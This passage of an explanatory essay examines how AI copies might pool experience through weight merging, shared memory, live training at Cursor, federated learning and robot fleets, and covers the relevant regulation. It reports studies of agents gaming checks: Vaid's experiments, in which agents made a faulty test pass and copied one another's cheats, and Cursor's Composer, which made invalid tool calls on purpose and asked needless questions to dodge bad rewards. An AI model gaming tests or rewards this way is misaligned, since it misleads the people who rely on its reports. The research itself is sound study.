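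If the copies average their weights after every small update, the picture of pooled experience is broadly right, because language models gained their general knowledge through this kind of lock-step training. It is also close to what Hinton described in the podcast passage quoted by CEOInterviews. The size of the network would limit how much the copies could learn, and they would never have separate careers.

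If the copies finish their courses first and merge once, the picture is probably wrong. If the *N* task vectors are perpendicular and all have length *r*, adding them with scale λ moves the merged model λ*r*√*N* from the starting weights. Merging works best near those weights, so a rough limit is that the merged model should move no further than one specialist did, which means λ can be at most 1/√*N*. With eight courses, the model can keep 35% of each change. With ten thousand, it can keep 1%, while plain averaging would keep 0.01%.

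The real result might be better than this. A model can often perform a task with much less than the full change, and whatever the courses have in common would survive at greater strength. Larger models and better methods would also help. But current methods already lose individual skills when merging three or four specialists, and they usually lose the most distinctive lessons first. After a single merge, the copies would probably all have the general knowledge common to the courses but retain little of what most individual courses taught.

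The essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published on Patel's website, says that merging many separately updated models may be harder than updating one user's model, but predicts that developers will eventually solve the problem. They may not need to wait until they can merge copies that have worked separately for years. A thousand bookkeeping copies could average their weights every night, or about 250 times in a working year.

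Rare lessons would still spread slowly. Suppose all sixty copies that use the bank with the doubled refunds correct the error fully each day, while the relevant weights stay unchanged in the other 940. Each night's average closes 6% of the remaining gap, so the shared model gets halfway to the correction after about eleven nights. If only one copy had found the error, that would take 693 nights, or nearly three working years.

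## Experiments on shared memory, where copies learn from each other's records

Nightly weight averaging might take years to spread a lesson that only one copy has learned, but a shared memory can make it available to every other copy the same day. However, each copy then has to find the right record among thousands, read it, and apply it to a case that is never quite the same. Several experiments from 2026 show how well current models do this.

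### How a copy finds the right record

Most systems work in much the same way. When a copy finishes a task, the system saves a record of it. A small separate network, called an embedding model, turns the record into a list of several hundred numbers, and it gives texts on similar subjects similar lists. When another copy starts a task, the embedding model does the same with the description of that task. If **q** is the list for the new task and **k** is the list for a stored record, the system calculates

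cos(**q**, **k**) = (**q** · **k**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**k**‖),

which is close to 1 when the texts are similar. The system then adds the highest-scoring records to the text that the copy reads before it acts.

A record chosen because it matches the whole task may not help a copy that gets stuck halfway through. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) therefore cut each record into overlapping excerpts of five steps. They filed each excerpt under the task, the five steps before it and what the agent could see just before it began. In a text game about household chores, an agent that has just opened an empty fridge can look up what others did next in the same position. At every step, the agent decides whether it needs a new excerpt, because irrelevant ones can distract it.

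The most similar excerpt isn't always the most useful, so Kim and colleagues trained a ranking program to choose one from the 20 most similar. They trained it on examples of how much each excerpt had helped, measured as the agent's score with the excerpt minus its score on the same task without any excerpt.

### Full records, advice and code

A store can hold full trajectories, short pieces of advice drawn from them, or code. For the bank that lists refunds twice, the trajectory would show every step the first copy took to find and fix the fault, the advice would be one sentence, and the code would be a short script that deletes the duplicates. The script is the easiest for other copies to use, since they can run it without understanding the problem.

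In *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several memory systems on simulated chores, shopping and science tasks, using a model with fixed weights. Without memory, the model succeeded 58.2% of the time on average. A system that stores advice raised this only to 59.7%, while one that stores full trajectories raised it to 80.8%. In the shopping test, advice lowered the success rate from 42.3% to 39.7%, while trajectories raised it to 73.7%. The trajectory system also learned from results which records to favour, so the form of the records may not explain the whole difference.

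In the Microsoft Research loop, written lessons instead worked better than raw trajectories, possibly because the tasks were different. An agent cleaning an apple can copy the steps another agent used to clean a cup, but a new grid puzzle needs different moves, so only the general lesson is useful. Much of bookkeeping is more like cleaning the apple, because earlier steps can be reused.

### Pooled records against a copy's own

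The clearest test of pooling used code. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let programming agents rewrite their own software. The language model stayed fixed, and the agents changed the program around it, which controls what tools the model has and how it goes about a task. Each round works like this:

1. The system picks two agents from an archive, favouring agents that score well and solve different problems from the others.
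2. It pools their records, which include their past changes to their own software, a failed attempt at a task, and the test results.
3. Each agent reads the pooled records and rewrites its own software.
4. The system tests the two new agents and adds them to the archive if they work.

Weng and colleagues compared pooling with an earlier method in which each agent saw only the records of its own line of descent. Both methods produced 60 agents for the harder test, which involves repairing real software projects. The best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks with pooling and 56.7% without it. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

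To find where the gain came from, the researchers identified nine important tools that agents had invented, such as better ways of editing files. The best pooled agent had eight of them, and the best isolated agent had five. Agents in the isolated run had invented the other four too, but on branches whose records the best agent never saw. The other fifty-nine bookkeepers are in the same position when one copy has found the refund fault but they can't see its records. A run on the harder test cost about $13,000, and the comparison appears to rest on one run of each method, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

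*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. On 301 questions that required multi-step reasoning and tool use, agents got 48.2% right with no memory, 46.8% with only their own records, 50.8% with only the shared store, and 52.2% with both. The researchers conclude that an agent's own experience contributed more than shared experience, but their results suggest the opposite. Removing the shared store lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while removing the agents' own records lowered it by only 1.3.

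These differences could be mostly luck. In a separate test on 45 questions, Li and colleagues changed two settings in ways that turned out not to affect which records the agents received, yet accuracy moved by up to 11 points. Random variation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so chance could easily produce a swing of about four points on 301 questions. With this model, all five rival memory systems did worse than no memory at all, which is also discouraging.

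Kim and colleagues had 34 different models read from one store, so their agents weren't strictly copies. In the household game, the average success rate rose from 47.1% to 55.1%, and to 64.3% with the best ranking program. On a website-use test, it rose from 18.2% to 20.5%, or about two more tasks out of 88. Kim and colleagues did not test agents that had only their own records.

| Experiment | Test | No memory | Own records | Pooled records |
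|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Software repair | 20.0% (first agent) | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | Several programming languages | 38.2% (first agent) | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Questions needing tools | 48.2% | 46.8% | 50.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Household game | 47.1% | Not tested | 55.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Using websites | 18.2% | Not tested | 20.5% |

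Hu and colleagues' earlier test on websites also favoured the shared pool. So pooled records usually beat an agent's own in these comparisons, but nobody gave a single agent as many records of its own as the pool contained. If all the copies have the same fixed weights, there is no obvious reason why it should matter which copy wrote a record. One copy doing all the tasks in sequence could build a store at least as good, but it would take longer.

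### More contributors, or just more records

A larger store is more likely to contain the right case. Suppose each copy has a 0.2% chance of having met a particular problem. The chance that at least one of *n* copies has met it is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ,

which is 18% for a hundred copies and 86% for a thousand.

An agent can do much better when it finds a record of the exact task it faces. In a side experiment by Kim and colleagues, one small model completed 16.6% of the website tasks without memory and 20.0% with the ordinary store. When they added records of other agents solving the same tasks, it completed 40.4%. They left such records out of their main results because they think exact matches would be rare in practice. Exact matches may be less rare among a thousand copies in the same trade, since sixty of them download the same faulty file every month.

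The direct evidence on whether the number of contributors matters is weak. Kim and colleagues enlarged their store of records in stages from a tenth of its full size, keeping each contributor's share the same. Success in the household game rose at every stage, while success on websites dipped at the halfway point and then recovered. This shows that more records can help, but not whether having more agents write them does. Three contributors had written 98.6% of the household records, yet the other 31 supplied nearly a third of the excerpts that agents retrieved. Variety may therefore matter more than volume, though the researchers did not measure how much those excerpts helped.

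Li and colleagues increased the number of agents from two to four to eight, and average accuracy rose from 40.4% to 47.2% to 55.0%. But each agent added records from 20 practice questions, so the shared store also grew fourfold. The test also had only 60 questions. Weng and colleagues always pooled two agents at a time.

### Training a model to use what it reads

Most of these agents had not been trained to use other agents' records. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training helps. They fine-tuned small models on easier types of household chore, showing them two full records of past runs each time. They then tested the models on harder types that had not appeared in training. The store did contain records of those types, so the models could read about chores they had never practised.

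With one model of eight billion parameters, the results on the harder chores were:

| Training | Reads records during the test? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 47.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 34.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuning with records in view | Yes | 88.5% |

The same training raised success on unfamiliar science tasks from 28.1% to 42.2%. Using records is therefore partly a skill, which a developer can train into the weights once. The developer can then freeze the weights and still benefit from the records that the copies write afterwards.

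The trained model could use its own mistakes. In one test on the harder chores, it failed all 61 tasks at the first attempt, then did substantially better after reading its failed attempts. On the science tasks, however, reading its first attempts made it worse. Poorly matched records could also do harm, even when they came from the right group of tasks. In one set-up, an untrained model's success rate on the harder science tasks fell from 18.0% with one record to 13.0% with four.

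The records in the main tests came from a scripted program that already knew how to do the chores, so the experiment tests learning from an expert more than pooling. A model fine-tuned only on the script's successful runs did outperform the script, scoring 94.1% on ordinary chores compared with 89.6%, but it did so without reading any records. Its gain came from leaving the script's failed runs out of the training data.

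None of these experiments compared the agents with people doing the same tasks. Weng and colleagues came closest by comparing theirs with agents whose software people had designed. Their best agent roughly matched a leading human-designed agent on one test, scoring 71.0% to its 71.8%, and beat a different one on a second test, 88.3% to 52.0%. This suggests that the pooled agents can design agent software about as well as human engineers or better, though the human-designed agents ran on a different language model. The results are little evidence of whether pooled memory can make a copy better than the best human programmer. Some tasks in these experiments, such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a table, are ones most people can already do without reading anyone's notes.

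### The saxophone and the notes

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel returns to his saxophone students, this time imagining an endless line of beginners who keep adding to their shared notes. He argues that no text they could write together would let a newcomer play well on the first try. "At some point, you have to accumulate the experience into the brain," he writes, and he expects the same to be true of many skills that AIs will need at work.

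If he is right, adding more copies to a shared memory will not help with such skills, because every copy that reads the notes will still be a beginner.

As a language model reads, it stores the results of its calculations for each word and can consult them when it processes later words. The commenter who told Byrnes, under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, that a model can read back its own notes also argued that these stored results can do much the same job as new weights. Once the model has written a clear explanation of an idea, reading it gives the model a compact internal version of the idea to build on. The model could write several explanations, use whichever works best, and learn to notice when it has failed to understand something. The commenter conceded that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach this. Byrnes still thought that a network with fixed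 weights would encounter the new ideas as if for the first time at every word.

Results from the household game give the commenter some support. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues found that one model without any extra training solved none of the harder chores on its own, but about 65% of them after reading four full records. What others had written down let a beginner succeed on the first try. But when the store contained records only of easier chores, the same model never solved more than 12% of the harder ones. It seems to have been following recorded steps more than learning skills it could apply to new chores.

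A saxophonist also needs control of breath and fingers, which nobody can learn from written instructions. A language model that already knows bookkeeping is more like an experienced player given a new piece. Written notes should help the model a lot with the factual parts of the job, but much less with the parts that are hard to put into words. None of these experiments tested whether a model could learn an entirely new set of concepts from notes, which is what Byrnes and the commenter disagree about.

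A copy can also read only a limited amount at once. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens (words or pieces of words) can hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million would hold about six hours, and ten billion about eight months. A thousand copies working together would produce those eight months of records in roughly six hours. Text takes up much less room than screenshots, but a copy would still see only a tiny part of a large store at once. In Kim and colleagues' system, it sees one five-step excerpt. Fine-tuning on the whole store avoids this limit because every record can affect the weights.

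### Bad habits travel the same way

Copies can also learn cheating from one another's records. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Preregistered means that Vaid fixed the design and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by having its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

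In most of the experiments, all the agents ran on the same OpenAI model. Only 7% cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' submissions, where an automatic check labelled each one as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and no one had planted a cheat. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

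Labelling cheats as rejected only partly prevented copying. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file copied it. A line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid considers two explanations, that an accepted cheat may look like permission and that it shows the agent a method that works when every honest method has failed. The second fits the fact that many agents copied even rejected cheats, and learning which methods work is also the reason shared memory is useful.

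Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three more rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because agents were more likely to have a cheating neighbour in later rounds and on the problem where cheating spread.

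Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if given early enough. In the networks, they held cheating at 12%. In the teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the system had already accepted the cheat.

The habit didn't always last. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first one cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% versus 32%). Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have lasting effects in a long-term memory or a training set.

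The same could happen in bookkeeping. Suppose a copy can't explain a difference of $43 between the ledger and the bank statement, so it records the money as "miscellaneous expenses", which its instructions forbid. The accounts now balance, so they pass the automatic check. Stores like that of Kim and colleagues keep only successful attempts, which normally keeps bad advice out, but here the store would save the cheat as a success. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. In this case the test might be an audit that finds the $43 months later, after hundreds of copies have read the record. Marking the record as wrong would then probably stop only some of them from repeating the trick, and Vaid did not test whether deleting it would work better.

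## Products that already learn from all their users, and the rules that restrain them

Some companies already train on pooled experience from their customers. One is Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on how people respond to it. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company. By the end of November, the product had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

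### From a user's reaction to new weights

Each cycle of Composer's training has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The company tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
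5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users and starts generating the next batch of records.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day. The speed matters because, as with OpenAI Five, training works best on records from the current version. User reactions are a noisy signal, so Cursor needs large batches to make any progress.

Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate, that the programmer is harder, and that learning from live use removes the need to simulate either. Bookkeeping copies that chase late payments wouldn't need simulated customers either, since real customers would reply to them.

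Cursor measured the results with an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, a 2.28% relative increase would bring that to about 82.

This is a small improvement for so much experience. A person reading full time for forty years at 250 words a minute would read about 1.2 billion words, or roughly 1.6 billion tokens. Composer therefore takes in more text in five hours than a person could read in a working life. Much of that text is probably repetitive, but a human programmer would expect to learn far more from a career's worth of other people's code, even if Composer's whole improvement came from a single cycle.

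### Two loopholes in the reward

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a bad reward by making an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. Its expected reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it does better by making a broken call, which gets the attempt discarded and earns 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

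The second loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too often. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply, and would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

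Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real customers notice when their work isn't done, so each attempt becomes a bug report. That is reasonable for failures users can see. But a programmer will probably just answer an unnecessary question, and may keep code with a hidden security flaw, which rewards the model. A bad habit also reaches everyone on a given version at once, since they all use the same weights.

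### A model that learned when to stay quiet

Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that the company needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next. At that rate, each version would handle 25 to 33 million requests.

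In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only when *p* is above 25%. Tab's reward of zero for doing nothing was deliberate, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer. In Composer, which people ask to do a job, much the same feature became a loophole.

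The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had become much less distracting, but most of what it learned from its millions of users was when not to make a suggestion.

### A keyboard that can't learn from one person

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated averaging, so what people type stays on their phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training rounds with at least 6,500 phones each, drawn from populations of 0.8 to 16.6 million. A model usually needs several thousand rounds before Google tests and releases it. The models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

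Gboard also limits how much any one person can teach the model. If Δᵢ is the weight change from phone *i*, the phone first shrinks it to a maximum length *C*:

Δᵢ′ = Δᵢ × min(1, *C* / ‖Δᵢ‖).

The server sums the shrunken changes and adds random noise, which had a standard deviation of 7*C* for one British English model. One phone can contribute at most *C*, so the noise hides its contribution, but sixty phones pushing in the same direction could contribute 60*C*, which would stand out. This method provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can reveal about any one user.

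The method could share the bookkeepers' correction for the refund problem if all sixty copies that use the bank had learned it. If only one had, the correction would be lost, because the server can't distinguish a rare discovery from private information.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard language model in production that trained on user data used differential privacy. It also reports that adapting small models to the way people type on phones improved key measures by 3% to 13%. Large models put too much strain on the current system of training on phones, so Google's engineers use the small models to pick out AI-written text that resembles real typing, then train a large proofreading model on it. The large model thus learns something from millions of phones without being trained on users' messages.

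### Robots that surpassed their operators

The gains have been larger for robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 96 two-armed robots running one shared model per task. The model began as an imitator, trained on human demonstrations and then on corrections from people who took over when a robot was about to fail. After that, the robots practised without new human examples, and people only reset the objects and recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

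The training program kept the successful attempts and used the failures to choose which successes to emphasize in training. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of its camera and joint data from just before the attempt ended. It searched the whole fleet's successes for moments that looked similar, and trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done there. A robot that dropped a charger could then learn from another that had picked one up from the same position.

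In the longest task, a robot had to put a phone and its accessories into a box and close the lid. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% after training with 96 robots, measured on two robots that had not contributed any data. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day. This took about 660 robot-hours, or four months of full-time work for one person.

Pooling didn't always help. With 16 robots, success reached only 86.7%, and with eight it fell below the starting level. The smaller fleets may not have collected successes that matched enough of the failures. When the researchers trained the 16-robot model on randomly chosen successes instead, its success rate was only 64.2%, so a large pool of good examples did harm without a way to choose among them.

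Across five tasks, the robots scored an average of 16.7 percentage points higher than people operating the same machines by remote control. This is a fair test of whether imitators can surpass their teachers, because people also gave the original demonstrations by remote control. But the operators packed the phone successfully only 75% of the time, and almost anyone could do better by hand.

The experiment held practice time per robot constant, so larger fleets also had more total experience. An earlier experiment, *SOP* (2026), measured how much time the extra robots saved. One robot restocking groceries took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, while four took 71.7 minutes. The four learned 2.4 times as fast but used about 287 robot-minutes, 65% more than the single robot. The shared model learned from human corrections throughout, so pooling can speed up imitation too.

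A fleet can also pool experience from different jobs. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 16 robots doing eight tasks, including making tea and mixing cocktails, and it reached an average success rate of 95%. This is still far from one model learning every job in the economy, because the robots did only eight tasks, in prepared workspaces.

### What a gain of two per cent can tell us

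Cursor's results count against the strong claim that merged copies would soon become superintelligent, but they are far from decisive. The company already has a huge number of copies doing real work and one set of weights that learns from all of them, which is much of what Patel's argument requires. The measured gains were a few per cent. Cursor's plans in May 2026 for "a major leap in model capability" relied on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much computing.

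However, Composer was already capable when it started to learn from live use, and small gains can add up over hundreds of updates. Its reward also came mostly from short interactions, with feedback arriving within an hour. Cursor expects people to judge finished work more clearly but less often as tasks get longer. The robots had a clear signal of success and more room to improve, and pooling cut their failure rate at packing phones from 20.8% to 1.7%.

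Neither result comes close to testing the individual human limit. The share of edits that users keep would reach its maximum of 100% if Composer did exactly what each programmer wanted, even if its code was no better than the best programmer's. People can often recognise good code that they couldn't have written, so user feedback could make a model somewhat better than its users, but it can't reward improvements that nobody notices.

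Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code differs from everyone else's. This fits Sutskever's expectation of specialised models better than Patel's idea of a single model that learns every job.

### Contracts and opt-outs

The customer's right to refuse is the most direct restraint on pooling today. Cursor doesn't train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, and the outside companies whose models it offers have generally agreed not to store that data or train on it. If a customer turns the mode off, Cursor may store and use their code and prompts.

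Companies differ in whether they learn from users' data by default. Gboard's federated learning is on unless the user turns it off, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*. JetBrains (2025), which makes programming tools, trains its models on customers' data only with their explicit permission. For business customers, detailed data collection stays off until an administrator enables it.

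AI laboratories usually have different rules for training on business and consumer data. Anthropic's commercial terms have barred it from training on business customers' content. In August 2025 it changed its consumer terms to let it train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. The change excluded business accounts. Anthropic also states in its coding tool's documentation that it can't train models on session transcripts that users submit through a satisfaction survey.

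These terms limit pooling itself, whether or not anyone documents it. If the building-supplies firm's contract bars training on its data, the developer can't put the lesson about refunds into the weights that the other fifty-nine copies use. But the terms exist to protect confidentiality, and they leave much pooling unrestricted. A firm with 200 bookkeeping copies can let them share a memory, since its contract only restricts what the developer does with the data. Customers can also give the developer permission to train on their data at any time.

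Opt-outs reduce the amount of experience but don't cap what a model can learn from the rest. If 90% of Tab's users had opted out, the company would still have had 40 million requests a day. Opt-outs may matter more for rare expertise. Law firms and banks have the most reason to keep their records private, and a model would need those records to become better than a specialist in tax fraud.

### Medical devices that change after approval

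Rules on medical software deal more with changes to the software than with pooling data from its users. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Because this would make frequent learning impractical, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

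In its final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Manufacturers should also explain whether updates will be automatic, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own.

Suppose a thousand hospitals use a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. Its manufacturer could collect images from all of them, retrain the program every month and send it back out, if the approved plan allowed this and each version passed the agreed tests. A copy that learned only from its own hospital would need the same approval, so the law restricts unapproved learning whether or not copies share anything. The law sets no limit on skill, so the program may become better than any radiologist as long as it keeps to its approved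 purpose.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in the first assessment and the technical documentation.

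Article 15 is more relevant to the risks of pooling. It requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This could happen if the bookkeeping copy hides an unexplained $43 under "miscellaneous expenses" and other copies then learn from its accounts. But the duty applies equally to a single copy that learns from its own mistakes, and it requires providers to manage such feedback loops but doesn't forbid them.

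Neither article yet binds anyone in practice. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Ordinary bookkeeping and coding assistance aren't on the list of high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including keeping documentation of a model's training and testing up to date. A laboratory could still retrain its model on pooled experience every night, but it would have to document what it was doing.

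In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel warns against locking in safety rules now, because many proposals assume that a developer finishes a model, has it checked and then releases it. He suggests that governments wanting to evaluate providers should inspect them every month or quarter. At Cursor's fastest pace, about 430 versions could come out between quarterly inspections, so inspectors would have to examine the training process and the company's own tests instead of each model. Lawmakers have partly anticipated this problem, since the American plans and the European exception both allow a process of change to be approved in advance. Both work best when the developer can predict what the system will learn, which is much easier for a program that reads X-rays than for one that learns from every kind of office work.

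### Commercial pressure to pool more

Patel expects competition to push laboratories away from these restraints. If models learn mainly from use, the company with the best model will attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and extend its lead. Delaying a new model's release will also become a greater disadvantage. He points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public only in June. A rival with a slightly worse model could have spent those four months learning from customers.

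He therefore predicts that laboratories will offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, especially for difficult and valuable work. Laboratories may also withhold their best models from companies that don't agree. Companies will hesitate, partly because an AI that has spent months learning how they operate would be hard to replace, so its maker could raise the price.

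That fear of being locked in doesn't depend on pooling. A model could learn one company's habits in weights that no other customer uses, and the company would be just as reluctant to start again with another provider. Laboratories could earn a good deal from this kind of learning without changing the contracts that forbid pooling.

Whether they go further probably depends on how much pooling improves their models. Gains like Composer's seem too small to justify turning away a large bank that wants to keep its records private. If pooling worked as well for office work as it did for the robots, they would have a much stronger incentive. Anthropic's change to its consumer terms shows that a lab will ask for more data when it sees a use for it.

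Customers also have little reason to share their best lessons. The building-supplies firm already knows about the doubled refunds, so sharing what it knows would help only the other fifty-nine firms, some of which may be its competitors. Each firm would do best to keep its own records private while using a model trained on everyone else's. A developer that wants the records will have to pay for them or require firms to share them in exchange for access to the model, as Patel predicts.

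## What human groups achieve when they can share only by language and example

If contracts or laws stopped developers from merging weights or training on pooled records, copies could still teach one another by explaining, demonstrating and writing things down. People have only ever shared knowledge in these ways, so the history of human groups gives some idea of how much copies could still gain from sharing under such a rule, and of what changes as more learners take part.

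### Copying the best person in the group

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built an influential model of this process to explain why the Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians had lost skills their ancestors possessed. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was fifteen to one, and the bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

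In the model, *N* people each try to copy whoever is best at some task. A learner most often ends up worse than that expert by an amount α, but luck and experiment spread the results out, and β measures the spread. The average skill in the group then changes each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with group size, because a larger group is more likely to contain a learner who outdoes the expert, and the next generation will copy that person. Skill rises only if *N* exceeds exp(α/β − 0.577).

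Suppose making a barbed arrow has an α of 8 and a β of 1, which puts the threshold for improvement at about 1,700 people. A group of 4,000 gains 0.87 units of skill per generation. A group of 800, Henrich's rough estimate of how many Tasmanians could learn such a skill from one another, loses 0.74. An easier skill with an α of 5 keeps improving in the smaller group. This fits Henrich's reading of the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better while bone tools vanished.

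The logarithm means that each extra learner helps less than the one before. Going from 1,000 learners to a million adds 6.9β per generation, the same as going from one to 1,000. Exact copying is possible for AI but not for people, and Henrich notes that it makes both α and β zero. If every copy of a model duplicated the best one, nothing would be lost, but the group would stop improving after the first round unless the copies' own work made them different again.

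### Doubts about Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that young people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not the best expert. Henrich had already allowed for this. If people copy the expert only a fraction *p* of the time, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*, but the threshold stays the same. The effect of group size disappears only if nobody ever seeks out a better teacher. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* by citing foragers who learn first from their parents and later from great hunters, which seems enough to keep *p* above zero.

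The Tasmanian evidence is weaker. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts the islanders are known to have given up, and these took little skill to make, since the maker just broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and teaching one another long songs and stories, all of which were probably harder to learn. Vaesen and colleagues also list seaworthy bark canoes, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull.

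Henrich's best counterargument is a comparison of Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, where the climate was similar and the people had bows, fishing nets, bird snares and sewn canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. But this compares only two places, and Henrich and colleagues later wrote that little in the theory depends on Tasmania. The island is safer to treat as an illustration of the model than as a test of it.

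### Fishing tools in Oceania

Pacific islands offer a better test because the sea limits contact between groups. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. Ridley's *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy* gives the examples of a one-part stick for prying clams off a reef and a 16-part crab trap with a baited lever.

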